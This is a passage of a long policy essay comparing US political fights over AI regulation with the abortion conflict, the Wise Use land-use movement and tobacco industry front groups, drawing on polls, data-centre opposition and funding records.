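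People who use AI are not necessarily accelerationists, either. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users want more regulation, as do 57% of people who say they love the technology. A Georgia Republican who jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*AJC poll*, 2026) that the government and the companies should both be accountable for it. People with such mixed feelings could support a compromise, so they are unlikely to join a fifty-year conflict, at least until someone persuades them to take a side.

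### Churches, women's organisations and their counterparts

An independent constituency is easier to keep when its members would meet anyway for other reasons. The Catholic Church had buildings, staff, newsletters and weekly gatherings before it began opposing abortion reform, and it still had them after the amendment failed in Congress. Women's organisations gave the abortion-rights side similar support. Staggenborg notes that the nationwide abortion-rights marches of January 2023 continued a series of women's marches that began after Trump's election in 2016, and drew on the same organisations and allies.

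The safety camp began with very little of this. Its early members had research institutes and donors to pay for experts, but no congregations. It has since gained possible allies with members of their own. National union leaders helped to found Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkouts, and Fox News (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV has called for strong oversight of AI. But unions focus mainly on jobs, and churches have many other subjects to preach about. The Catholic Church kept abortion a central cause for half a century, and no organisation of comparable size has done the same with AI.

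Accelerationism is no better placed. The investors behind it have plenty of money, but people don't belong to a venture capital firm the way they belong to a parish.

### Places to fight

Activists in both contests have many venues. Abortion activists have used Congress, state legislatures, federal and state courts, ballots, judicial confirmation hearings, pavements outside clinics, and campaigns aimed at corporations, doctors and the military. People who want to restrict AI can also try Congress, the fifty state legislatures, the courts and the ballot, unless federal law closes some of these venues. They can also go to local councils, since data centres need land and permits.

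Local victories achieve less in the AI contest than in the abortion conflict. When Ohio's voters protected abortion, clinics there could rely on that protection whatever Texas did. If Ohio banned the training of very large AI models, a company could train them in Texas and sell access to people in Ohio. Ohio could regulate the sale, but that would not remove the danger that most worries safety advocates. Similarly, a developer blocked from building a data centre in one county can try the next. California is a partial exception, since many of the leading companies are there.

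The contrast is less sharp than it used to be. By 2020, more than half of American abortions were done with pills, which, like software, cross state lines easily. Some opponents of abortion responded by seeking limits on the pills and on travel to other states, and the dispute continued in court. A contest of this kind can therefore continue even when state borders are weak, but weak borders push it towards national venues, where each side can lose more at once.

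### Partisan sorting

Partisan sorting, in which supporters of each side gather in opposite parties, came after the abortion conflict had started. The Sentience Institute dates abortion's prominence in American politics to the late 1960s. In 1967 Ronald Reagan, then the Republican governor of California, signed a law loosening the state's ban. Republican presidents had appointed five of the seven justices in the Roe majority, and a Congress with large Democratic majorities passed the Hyde Amendment, which restricted federal funding for abortion. By 1980 the Republican platform endorsed a constitutional amendment against abortion and the Democratic platform opposed one, but voters took longer to divide along party lines.

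Sorting therefore can't explain how the conflict began, but it helps explain why it continued. It gave each side a party that would nominate judges, raise money and treat every election as a threat to the cause or a chance to rescue it. Sorting is still incomplete. Kansas usually votes Republican, but its voters kept the state's abortion protections by a wide margin.

Public opinion on AI shows signs of the same process. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks the share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Among Democrats, that share rose from 31% in 2021 to 56% in June 2026. Among Republicans, it rose from 45% in 2021 to 59% in 2023, then fell to 49% by June 2026. The most ideological voters account for most of the change. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats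 and fallen 14 points among conservative Republicans, but it has barely changed among moderates in either party.

This is what one would expect early in partisan sorting, since strong partisans follow their leaders most closely. But some of the shift may be a reaction to the president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively. Because Democrats usually favor regulation, their doubt probably reflects distrust of the Trump administration rather than a view about AI itself, and it could change under the next administration.

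People agree much more about regulation itself. The Annenberg survey asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In October, the Georgia poll asked 1,000 likely voters whether the government should do more or leave companies to regulate themselves. Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked Americans the same month whether they wanted more or less regulation. In May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether rules should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released by the University of Maryland in July, reports national support for a new federal agency that would monitor AI programs and enforce regulation.

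| Poll | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution (Georgia only) | Government should do more | 82% | 61% | 21 points |
| Navigator Research | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Fox News | Protect the public first | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
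| Program for Public Consultation | Create a federal AI agency | 85% | 79% | 6 points |

Most Republicans gave the pro-regulation answer in every poll. The gap between the parties is widest in the Annenberg poll, where that answer also criticises the government's record while a Republican is president, and in Georgia, where the alternative was to leave the matter to companies. It nearly disappears when the question is about a particular agency. There is also no sign that the gap is growing. In Annenberg's earlier survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans gave the pro-regulation answer, and the difference between that 24-point gap and the later 22-point gap is well within the margin of error.

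The parties differ more about speed and about China. An AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans also cared more about competing with China. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. These differences depend heavily on the wording of the question. When the Maryland researchers asked voters in competitive states and districts about international treaties to regulate large-scale AI, large majorities of both parties supported them.

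Americans are therefore sorting by party on how they feel about AI and how fast they want it to develop, but not yet on whether to regulate it. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had the advantage on AI, so both can still compete for the issue. The midterm elections may have changed this. According to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli article that draws on Politico's reporting, four Republican districts targeted by pro-regulation groups went to the Democrats. If the politicians who owe their seats to AI regulation are mostly Democrats, Republican voters may come to see it as a Democratic cause.

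### Would a mass movement make AI policy worse?

Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that trying to build a mass movement for AI safety would do more harm than good. Safety advocates might instead conclude from the abortion conflict that they need such a movement, with roots outside their own circle.

Leicht points out that most people who want AI regulated worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies rather than loss of control. A large movement would therefore have to recruit through those concerns, using simple messages, but useful safety policy is complicated and keeps changing. A movement founded to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a legal threshold at a fixed amount of training computation, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Experts can drop such a demand quickly, but people who marched for it may see the change as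 betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. An AI safety movement would have no similar measure of extinction risk, and so no agreed way to tell when to change course. Leicht expects that more popular related causes would take it over.

Leicht also thinks the attempt would spoil support that already exists. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He attributes the vote partly to senators' belief that opposition to the ban was genuine. If donors had been paying to build that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf. Protesters' mistakes would also damage the experts, especially where both took money from the same funders. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can clearly tell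 them apart.

Supporters of a broader base answer that the older strategy of persuading officials no longer works under a hostile administration, and that votes count no matter who encouraged people to cast them. Leicht replies that politicians care about 5,000 activists only as a sign of what many other voters think, and that this sign loses its value if someone arranged the activism.

The midterms gave the broad-base side its best evidence so far. In ynet's account, pro-regulation groups outspent their opponents by $44.4 million to $27.9 million and succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into talk of jobs, children's safety and data centres. Democrats ran no election advertisements mentioning data centres between 2020 and 2024, but they ran 659 in this cycle. However, Alex Bores, the safety camp's leading candidate in New York, lost his primary despite $19 million in support.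 And with 67% of adults disapproving of Trump's handling of AI, some of the winners might have won without the campaign. One of them, Will Lawrence of Michigan, campaigned against local server farms, and it is unclear whether he and others like him will vote for strict tests of frontier models. If they don't, Leicht will have been right about what happens to the message, even though his opponents were right about how to win elections.

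The abortion case counts against one of Leicht's claims. The anti-abortion movement changed its demands many times in 49 years, from an amendment to funding limits, waiting periods and six-week bans, and kept its members because each demand plainly served the goal of ending Roe. A ban on superintelligence might be a similar goal, although safety advocates would find progress harder to observe than anti-abortion activists, who could see each restriction take effect. The case also weakens the charge of astroturf, which works best against supporters who have no reason of their own to take part. The Catholic Church openly helped to organise the early opposition to abortion, but it would have made little sense to call its parishioners fake.

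Leicht proposes separate, narrow groups, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. This resembles early abortion reform, when NARAL could move between venues because it worked with religious, medical and feminist groups that had different skills.

His worry about the message is harder to answer. In Ireland's 2018 referendum on repealing the country's abortion ban, the winning campaign mostly told the stories of women whose wanted pregnancies had gone wrong. It left out migrants, transgender people and women who did not want a child. Emma Burns, a legal scholar who took part, thinks the campaign could not have won otherwise, but that it hurt the people it left out. A broad campaign on AI would face the same temptation, and the obvious thing to leave out is extinction, which came last among the public's worries in the Seismic poll.

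## Was Wise Use a real movement or an industry campaign, and what does that say about accelerationism?

Wise Use was an industry campaign with a real following. Mining, timber and ranching interests paid for much of its organisation, but the anger of the rural people who joined was real, and the industries could not always control it. Accelerationism has plenty of money but no comparable following. The disputes over data centres are the part of the AI contest most like the old disputes over western land, and in them most rural people oppose the industry.

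### The Sagebrush Rebellion

The federal government owns about half the land in the American West, including 86% of Nevada. For most of the twentieth century it let ranchers, miners and loggers use this land on easy terms. In 1976 Congress passed the Federal Land Policy and Management Act with support from both parties. The act tightened the rules and required a review of which areas should become wilderness, where most development is prohibited. Several western legislatures responded by passing laws that declared federal land belonged to the states.

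No state tried to enforce its law claiming federal land. John Leshy, then a lawyer at the Interior Department, told Searchlight New Mexico that Nevada's attorney general asked for a meeting after the state passed its version. Leshy's colleagues expected a lawsuit, but the attorney general wanted a promise that Nevada's counties would keep receiving federal payments for the land the state had just claimed.

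Ronald Reagan sided with the rebels in his 1980 campaign and made James Watt, who had run an industry-funded legal foundation, his interior secretary. Watt relaxed grazing restrictions, sped up mining permits and consulted western governments. He said openly he meant to defuse the rebellion, and he largely succeeded, because many rebels wanted easier use of the land more than title to it. When the administration proposed selling 35 million acres, ranchers who feared losing their grazing fought the sale.

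Watt also helped his opponents recruit. Between 1979 and 1983, membership of the Wilderness Society rose from 48,000 to 100,000, and that of the Sierra Club from 181,000 to 346,000. The side with an ally in office relaxed while the threatened side grew, as the theory of mutual mobilisation predicts. Accelerationists, by contrast, launched their largest political fund after a friendly president took office, perhaps because the states could still regulate them.

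Fleetwood (2021), in *Stewardship of the Land*, argues that Watt changed what the opposition asked for. The Sagebrush rebels had talked about states' rights, but Watt said that Washington elites were shutting ordinary westerners out of their own land, and he described his policies as a "balance" between protection and use. In 1982 a conservative think tank hired the writer Ron Arnold to write Watt's biography, and Arnold used the same language when he started his own movement.

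### What Arnold and Gottlieb wanted

Arnold, a former Sierra Club member, worked with Alan Gottlieb, a gun-rights fundraiser, at the Center for the Defense of Free Enterprise in Washington State. In August 1988 Arnold held a conference in Reno, Nevada, which more than 200 organisations and individuals attended or supported. *Arnold and Gottlieb Publish The Wise Use Agenda* (Brick, 2023) lists among them the timber companies Boise-Cascade and Louisiana-Pacific, the National Cattlemen's Association, a Nevada association of miners and prospectors, the off-road vehicle group Blue Ribbon Coalition, and the National Rifle Association.

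The conference led to a book, *The Wise Use Agenda*, which Gottlieb edited and Arnold's publishing house released in 1989. Its 25 main goals included:

- clear-cutting the last ancient forests;
- opening national parks and wilderness areas to mining and drilling;
- drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge;
- ending protection for "nonadaptive species" such as the California condor;
- civil penalties for people who challenged development on federal land.

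The book also proposed a "Global Warming Prevention Act", under which companies would log old forests to make way for young trees, which supposedly absorb more carbon dioxide.

Arnold called this a middle way between extreme environmentalism and extreme industrialism. He took the name from Gifford Pinchot, the first head of the US Forest Service, who had used "wise use" to describe conservation. In 1991 Arnold told *Outside* magazine that he liked the phrase because it was ambiguous and fit into headlines. He also said he was out to destroy the environmental movement.

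The coalition's members had different concerns, but many in the West depended on cheap access to federal land. A mining law of 1872 let companies buy mineral rights for as little as $2.50 an acre, and ranchers paid about a fifth of the market rate for grazing. Environmental groups sought to reform these terms, which threatened both large companies and family ranches. Off-road vehicle riders wanted the trails kept open. In the East, where there is little federal land, activists campaigned over "takings", arguing that government must compensate owners whenever a regulation stops them from making full use of their property. This could appeal to a retired couple with a wet field as much as to a property developer.

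### Who paid

Gottlieb raised money by direct mail, sending letters to lists of likely donors. Beder's *Enrolling the Alienated* quotes him second-hand as saying that his Wise Use letters had a better return than his gun letters and a larger average gift, more than $40 compared with about $18.

Beder takes the remark as a sign that the leaders had no real concern for workers, and Gottlieb does sound like a man pleased with a product. But strangers were sending him $40 of their own money, which is some of the best evidence that the cause had supporters who weren't hired by any company. He did not say how many people donated, so we can't tell whether their gifts could have kept the movement going.

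Companies mostly funded Wise Use's largest grassroots group, People for the West!, which campaigned to preserve the 1872 mining law. According to The American Prospect, Audubon Society researchers found that corporate donors provided about 96% of the group's $1.7 million budget in 1992. Membership cost $5, and the group claimed 30,000 members by the end of the 1990s. Dues from that many members would have raised $150,000 a year, less than a tenth of the 1992 budget.

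### The case that companies created it

Arnold himself described Wise Use as a tool for industry. In 1988 he told resource companies to give citizens' groups the money and get out of the way, because "citizen's groups have credibility and industries don't". He also told Canadian timber executives that a local group, unlike a company, could appeal to the sanctity of the family and the natural wisdom of country people.

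Some companies organised directly. Plum Creek, a timberompany in Montana, broke state election law by using flyers in pay envelopes to urge workers to rally against a Democratic congressman. The Snohomish County Property Rights Alliance in Washington State called itself a grassroots group, but it took money from construction interests and its director came from the Seattle builders' association.

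Critics add that timber companies cut jobs themselves, then paid for a campaign to turn workers' anger on environmentalists. The industry funded the Oregon Lands Coalition to persuade loggers that environmental rules would put them out of work. Brick attributes most of the jobs lost in the industry to new machinery, and Beder also blames the export of unmilled logs.

A 1995 campaign in Washington State tested the movement's popularity. A pro-development group wanted a strict takings law. Under state rules, a petition with enough signatures could send the proposal directly to the legislature, and the governor could not veto it. A month before the deadline, the campaign had 12,000 of the 182,000 signatures it needed. Builders, estate agents and timber companies then raised $200,000 in three days and hired a Californian firm to collect the rest. The legislature passed the law in April. Environmentalists,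 with help from unions, churches and the League of Women Voters, gathered 231,122 signatures in less than three months to force a public vote. Development interests spent $1.5 million defending the law, and in November voters rejected it by 60% to 40%.

A cause with many volunteers would not have been 170,000 signatures short with a month to go. The American Prospect's writer worked for the Western States Center, which tracked developers' political donations, and was plainly on the environmentalists' side, but that doesn't change the result of the vote. The result shows that the law lacked support across the state, but it is weak evidence of how loggers and small landowners felt, because voters in and around Seattle took part too.

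### The case that the grievances were real

Some of the best evidence that Wise Use drew on real grievances comes from environmentalists. In a newsletter hostile to the movement, the Environmental Research Foundation (1993) warned readers against dismissing everyone in it as a fanatic. Small ranchers, miners and loggers had been under severe financial pressure throughout the 1980s, when timber jobs in the West fell by 26% and mining jobs by 44%. Many were sincere people afraid of losing their way of life. John Rousch, a former chairman of the Nature Conservancy, admitted that environmentalists and officials had been insensitive to small landowners, and that this had given opportunists an opening.

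Some of the leaders had grievances of their own. Chuck Cushman, who co-sponsored the Reno conference through his own group, owned land inside Yosemite National Park. He fought off a government attempt to take it in the 1970s, and other landowners began calling him for help.

High Country News (1996) sent the reporter Heather Abel to a convention of about 300 ranchers, loggers and miners in Casper, Wyoming. Donn Zea, a lobbyist for the California Forestry Association, worked hardest to make them useful to industry. He told them to stop complaining about dying towns, drop the jokes about spotted owls and talk about local control. The organisers had given him no place on the programme, so he repeated his advice to people in the aisles between speeches, some of which were about United Nations plots. Abel accepted that industry financed the movement, but wrote that "financing is one thing; control,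 even influence, is another". If industry had simply hired these supporters, they would have been easier to manage.

Other activists acted without visible help from companies. On 4 July 1994 the Nevada rancher Dick Carver used a bulldozer to open a closed road on Forest Service land, forcing a federal employee out of the way. About 200 people, many of them armed, cheered him on. McCarthy's *Environmentalism, wise use and the nature of accumulation in the rural west* notes that local people planned and publicised the protest. His *First world political ecology* argues from research in the rural West that common assumptions about people's motives in such disputes are mistaken or incomplete. It draws on the idea of a "moral economy", a community's shared sense of who is entitled to what. A rancher whose family has grazed the same federal land for four generations may feel that he has a right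 to it, even though the government owns it.

The two readings are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest, because one mainly concerns Wise Use's funding and the other its members' motives. Company money explains how scattered local complaints acquired a national organisation and why the agenda included so much that mining and oil firms wanted, but not why Carver drove the bulldozer. If the companies had withdrawn, People for the West! would have lost nearly all its income, but many of its members would still have been angry and gone to county meetings. Wise Use therefore had an independent constituency, but it was too small and poor to run a national campaign.

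Most of Wise Use doesn't fit the definition of a front group either. People for the West! acknowledged its funding from the mining industry, although The American Prospect complains that such groups did little to publicize their sponsors.

### What Wise Use won and lost

Wise Use was much better at stopping its opponents' plans than at achieving anything new. Its activists turned the dispute over logging in the Pacific Northwest into a choice between jobs and owls, and environmentalists struggled to answer. Cushman helped organise ranchers and loggers against a planning document for Yellowstone that many of them feared would lead to more wilderness. The 1872 mining law survived, and in Massachusetts a group called Friends of the Rivers stopped a federal plan to protect the upper Farmington River.

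The movement's own programme did badly. Counties in the rural West considered ordinances that would have adapted federal environmental law to local "custom and culture", but environmentalists defeated one from Boundary County, Idaho, in court in 1994. That year landowners tested more than thirty takings claims in court and won two. Congress passed the California Desert Protection Act despite heavy lobbying, though Wise Use groups weakened it.

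The movement had its best chance after the 1994 elections, when Republicans took control of Congress and it gained influence there. According to EBSCO's *Wise-use movement*, Congress interfered with how agencies carried out laws such as the Endangered Species Act, but overturned no major environmental laws because the public still supported them. By the summer of 1996, Abel reported, a backlash was threatening to remove some of the movement's allies from office. EBSCO's article concludes that Wise Use damaged the image of environmentalists but did not persuade Americans to accept its view of how to balance nature against human needs.

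The fight over public land ended close to a policy stalemate. Environmentalists failed to reform the mining law, and Wise Use failed to open the parks. Inaction by Congress would also suit accelerationists, but they need local officials to act, because a company can't build a data centre without zoning approval, water and electricity.

### From public land to climate

The sociologist Robert Brulle estimated that Wise Use grew from 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995, although such counts are rough because almost any local group could adopt the label. The movement then dispersed into other campaigns. Several of its national organisations joined industry-sponsored coalitions against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Many of its activists later worked for broader conservative organisations, including Americans for Prosperity, which received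 money from the Koch brothers, and others joined the Tea Party protests against government spending and taxes. There they met opponents of climate policy who had come from free-market think tanks and corporate public relations.

Brulle examined the funding of this wider opposition in his 2014 study, *Institutionalizing Delay*. He used tax records to find the income of 91 advocacy groups, think tanks and trade associations that had opposed action on climate change, and matched them with records of grants from 140 foundations between 2003 and 2010. Together the organisations took in just over $900 million a year, of which an average of $64 million came from foundations he could identify, most of them conservative. He also found a growing use of donor-directed funds, which pass on money without revealing the original donor.

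The $900 million was the organisations' whole income, and many of them also worked on taxes, health care and other subjects, so the study doesn't show how much they spent on climate. The foundation grants Brulle could trace made up only about 7% of the total. The study is more useful for showing how the opposition was organised. By then it had permanent offices, paid staff and donors who disliked regulation in general, and it no longer depended on ranchers turning out for meetings.

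Accelerationism could last in the same way, but only if it became a standing cause of conservative think tanks and donors, who would keep funding it after AI investors lost interest. Few voters saw carbon dioxide as a local problem, which also gave the climate opposition an advantage that accelerationists currently lack.

### Data centres and the rural base

Accelerationism has some unpaid supporters, such as the early e/acc bloggers, and many would presumably carry on if the super PACs closed. But they are scattered across the internet, whereas Wise Use members lived near one another and could fill a county hearing. In 2026, most of the people filling county hearings about AI were there to stop it.

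Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to new projects, counted 75 that local resistance blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, worth about $130 billion. Stan (2026) notes in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* that this matched the figure for all of 2025. Some of the delayed projects may still go ahead. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same winter, with groups in 49 states. Opponents held 142 protests in 42 states on one weekend in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Over 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers*.

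Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, reports that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local meetings were against new projects. That figure exaggerates the opposition, because people who don't mind a data centre seldom spend an evening saying so. Polls avoid this problem, and they also show large majorities against:

- **Gallup:** 71% did not want a data centre in their area, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans.
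- **Heatmap Pro, August:** 75% of 2,045 registered voters opposed one near their community. Strong supporters had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year.
- **Rasmussen Reports, November:** 57% would oppose one locally.

The Week's *The data center backlash* (2026) reports the Gallup figures. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* came out after the midterm elections, and its figure may be lower because of a different question or sample rather than a change in public opinion.

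Rural opposition matters most for the comparison with Wise Use. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that rural opponents of local data centres outnumbered rural supporters by 63 percentage points, compared with 43 points among Republicans overall. In Utah, a centre of both the Sagebrush Rebellion and Wise Use, the Republican president of the state senate and two local commissioners lost their primaries after helping to approve a 62-square-mile data centre site. A Kentucky farming family turned down an offer of ten times the value of its land.

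Rural residents have largely changed sides on new building, but their complaint has changed less. Wise Use members said that distant people were deciding what happened to their land and water, and opponents of data centres say the same. In the 1990s those distant people were federal officials and urban environmentalists, and companies offered themselves as allies. Now the companies are the outsiders, and the president is urging towns to accept them. Trump wrote on Truth Social that communities would refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Dawn Vogel, a Republican county supervisor who backed a local moratorium, replied that people cannot drink data. Zea's advice to talk about local control would help Vogel more than the industry.

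Opponents of data centres now face the charge of astroturfing that was once made against Wise Use. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that energy commentators accuse national environmental funders of paying for supposedly spontaneous groups, and that a developer in Utah claims opponents came in by bus. Some national money may well be involved, as it was in Wise Use. But in New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people came to a meeting in a room built for 80, less than two weeks after a proposed data centre became public, and the council voted unanimously against it. An experienced activist helped, but an outside funder would have had trouble producing that crowd so quickly.

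Safety advocates can't assume that data centre opponents are on their side. In a June survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners, cited by The Week, 63% of these opponents had a negative view of AI and only 8% lived near a facility. This suggests that dislike of the technology is part of the motive. But the 8% is weaker evidence than it seems, because most Americans don't live near a data centre and people often object to proposed ones. Many opponents talk about water, noise and electricity bills, and would have no reason to care if the same model came from a data centre far away.

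### Unions and towns that want them

Construction unions are the industry's closest equivalent to the loggers of Wise Use. TechRadar reports that labour unions have generally been more favourable to data centres than the public, because the projects bring steady building work at good wages. The construction unions are a real constituency with their own members and money. But organised labour is divided, since some national union leaders back Irreplaceable.

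Data centre jobs differ from those in a timber town. A policy group with backing from Meta projects that 3,000 planned facilities will create 4.7 million temporary construction-related jobs and 700,000 permanent ones. Even if this estimate from an interested party is right, that is nearly seven temporary jobs for each permanent one, and about 230 permanent jobs per site. Loggers who joined Wise Use were defending work they already had, whereas most people who live near a proposed data centre lose no job if the company builds elsewhere. The electricians who want the work may not live nearby.

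Some places welcome data centres for the taxes. Loudoun County, Virginia, home to one of the world's largest clusters, has long used the revenue to hold down homeowners' tax rates. Other towns probably accept data centres with little fuss and get less attention than places with arrests and packed meetings. Heatmap Pro counts more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned construction, out of more than 20,000 in the country, though many of the rest have never received a proposal. The Utah primaries suggest that residents don't always support data centres when their officials do.

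Neither the unions nor these towns are an independent constituency for accelerationism itself. An electrician can want a data centre built and also want the government to test every model that runs in it. A county treasurer needs the tax revenue from the building, but has no stake in whether its owner must report safety incidents. The unions and towns would fight a pause on construction, but they have little reason to fight most of the other rules that safety advocates propose.

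The opposition could also shrink if companies address its practical complaints, as Watt did with the Sagebrush rebels. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres, rather than other customers, pay for the centres' grid upgrades. If that becomes law and the companies find ways to use less water, some of the 833 groups may decide they have won. Safety advocates would then lose allies without getting any limit on AI models.

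## How did tobacco front groups work, and are AI advocacy groups similar?

Tobacco front groups let cigarette companies fight regulation in other people's names. The companies paid the organisers, drafted the letters and chose which laws to oppose, while smokers, taxpayers and small businesses spoke in public. AI industry groups gather supporters in some of the same ways, but the industry's main political fund has to name its donors. The remaining secrecy in the AI contest is mostly about who funds the non-profit groups on both sides that can keep their donors private.

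Researchers can follow the cigarette companies' campaign in unusual detail because lawsuits forced the companies to open their internal files. In *‘To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts’*, Fallin, Grana and Glantz (2014) searched an online archive of more than 80 million pages for a few names, then searched for the new names that turned up in the memos.

### Recruiting smokers

By the late 1980s, non-smokers' campaigns were persuading more and more towns to restrict smoking. The public distrusted the cigarette companies, so the companies looked for other people to speak for them. RJ Reynolds and Philip Morris each set up a group for American smokers. According to Tobacco Tactics, a research website at the University of Bath, the industry has created or planned such groups in at least 26 countries since 1979.

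*The Tobacco Industry's Smoke Screen*, a 1989 article in the Christian Science Monitor, described how a local group began. At an introductory meeting, nobody mentioned the health effects of smoking or the rights of non-smokers. The organisers then asked the audience to sign up for a monthly meeting. RJ Reynolds supplied a free telephone hotline, a guide to fighting local ordinances, and a newsletter with alerts about smoking laws in the major states. The Tobacco Institute, the companies' joint lobbying arm, provided draft letters and preprinted postcards to send to public officials.

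RJ Reynolds also employed field coordinators, who recruited members, held meetings and provided agendas. According to Fallin and colleagues, the coordinators handed out petitions, letters to newspaper editors and a script for telephoning elected officials. In 1993 two former coordinators began running a public relations firm called Ramhurst, with RJ Reynolds's support, and within a year it was managing the groups.

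Philip Morris drew up its own plan in July 1993, complaining in the draft that even politicians from tobacco states were "losing heart" for defending smokers. With the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, the company created the National Smokers Alliance, provided almost all of the group's funding and presented it as independent. The alliance's president, Tom Humber, had handled the Philip Morris account at Burson-Marsteller. SourceWatch's *National Smokers Alliance*, a wiki entry hostile to the industry, adds that the alliance kept its funders' names off its materials and paid hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed students, to sign up members.

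Tobacco companies also recruited people to attend public meetings. In 1997 the board of health in Winthrop, Massachusetts, considered ending tobacco sales in the town. Philip Morris phoned local smokers to tell them about the hearing, looking for people who were "articulate" and "strongly opposed". *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts* reports that between 200 and 400 people came, and that most spoke or sided against the plan. The smokers may well have meant what they said, since they would have had to leave town to buy cigarettes. But most of the board probably didn't know how many of them had come because of a phone call. The same caution applies to data centre hearings, where a large turnout shows that people care about the issue but doesn't show who prompted them to come.

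### Why few groups became self-sustaining

RJ Reynolds hoped that its organisation, the Partisan movement, would eventually run itself, but neither it nor most of the other groups did. Smith and Malone (2003) found that many smokers did not want to defend their habit, and many even supported the clean indoor air laws and cigarette taxes that the companies were asking them to fight.

According to Smith and Malone, another obstacle was that the companies wanted volunteers but also wanted to control them. An independent smokers' group might have accepted a ban in hospitals or asked for safer cigarettes. A company that paid for the group to oppose all restrictions could not allow that. But members who only read from a script have little reason to feel that the group is theirs, or to keep it going once the money stops.

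The industry's advertising may have made recruitment harder. Smith and Malone (2006), in *‘We will speak as the smoker’*, point out that the companies' commercial image of the smoker could contradict their political one. Cigarette advertisements usually showed people enjoying themselves, but a rights campaign needs people with a complaint. In June 1994, RJ Reynolds tried to combine the two in a newspaper advertisement showing a man in front of a pickup truck. He said he was "not a moaner or a whiner" but was getting fed up with the government.

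AI companies would face part of this problem if they tried to organise their users. A majority of frequent users want more regulation, much as many smokers supported clean air laws. But many smokers wished they could quit, while most chatbot users seem to like using one. They might readily defend it against a law that threatened to take it away. Most safety proposals would not do that, because they concern models that companies have not yet built.

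### Hiding tobacco in a larger cause

RJ Reynolds did better when it stopped talking about smoking. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) reconstructs the history of a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back, using about 200 of the more than 3,000 documents screened.

RJ Reynolds faced two federal threats in early 1994. In February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it intended to regulate tobacco as a drug. In April the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a rule on indoor air in workplaces that allowed smoking. In October the public relations firm Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin proposed a coalition to RJ Reynolds and took the coalition's name from the pickup truck advertisement. The coalition's resolution asked politicians to shrink government and cut needless regulation. It did not have to mention cigarettes, because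 a general freeze on new rules would stop the tobacco rules too.

The first list of members, from North Carolina, included tobacco growers and wholesalers. By early 1995 a national list of 39 organisations had replaced it, with no obvious tobacco companies or growers. At least 18 of the 39 had taken money from the tobacco industry, and another three had begun as offshoots of groups that had. The list also included Arnold and Gottlieb's Center for the Defense of Free Enterprise, the home of Wise Use. Apollonio and Bero found no tobacco money going to the Center, though records of such payments are incomplete. Arnold and Gottlieb had strong reasons to join an attack on regulation without being paid.

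The coalition named March 1995 "Regulatory Revolt Month" and held rallies in 12 states. RJ Reynolds recruited Mario Diaz-Balart, a Florida state senator, to speak at one of them without mentioning tobacco. In its literature, the coalition claimed that civic groups across the country had started the movement in response to government waste. By August, people from member organisations were signing newspaper articles that RJ Reynolds had written. Some groups and individuals also asked to join without the company approaching them. By the start of 1996, the federal threat had receded and the coalition had almost disappeared from the company's files.

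Apollonio and Bero call the coalition "an unqualified success", but their evidence supports a weaker claim. In February 1995 the House of Representatives passed a freeze on new federal regulations in nearly the same words as the coalition's resolution, but Apollonio and Bero found no evidence of whether this was deliberate. Republicans had just won control of Congress on a promise to cut regulation, which lobbyists for several industries had helped write. OSHA did not withdraw its rule until December 2001, years after the coalition had faded. The case is much better evidence of how a company hid its role than of how much it achieved by doing so. An academic article in 2002 seems to have been the first to connect the coalition to tobacco in print.

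One industry can supply much of the opposition to a policy, as it did in a later British campaign against a proposal to make cigarette companies sell their products in plain packs. *Standardised tobacco packaging* found that eighty-two organisations with financial links to tobacco companies carried out 60% of all activity against the plan, and the companies themselves another 28%. The organisations were rarely open about these links. They produced most of the opposition's research and public statements, while the companies did most of the direct lobbying. Britain still made plain packs compulsory.

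### The links to the Tea Party

Fallin and colleagues argue that tobacco companies also helped create the conditions for the Tea Party protests of 2009, which some Wise Use activists joined. In 1990 Tim Hyde, who directed RJ Reynolds's field operations, proposed building "a movement" around freedom, choice and privacy, with a local branch of volunteers and an intellectual branch in Washington and New York. One field coordinator later explained that anti-tax groups were natural partners because they opposed cigarette taxes like any other tax, and nobody had to defend smoking to them.

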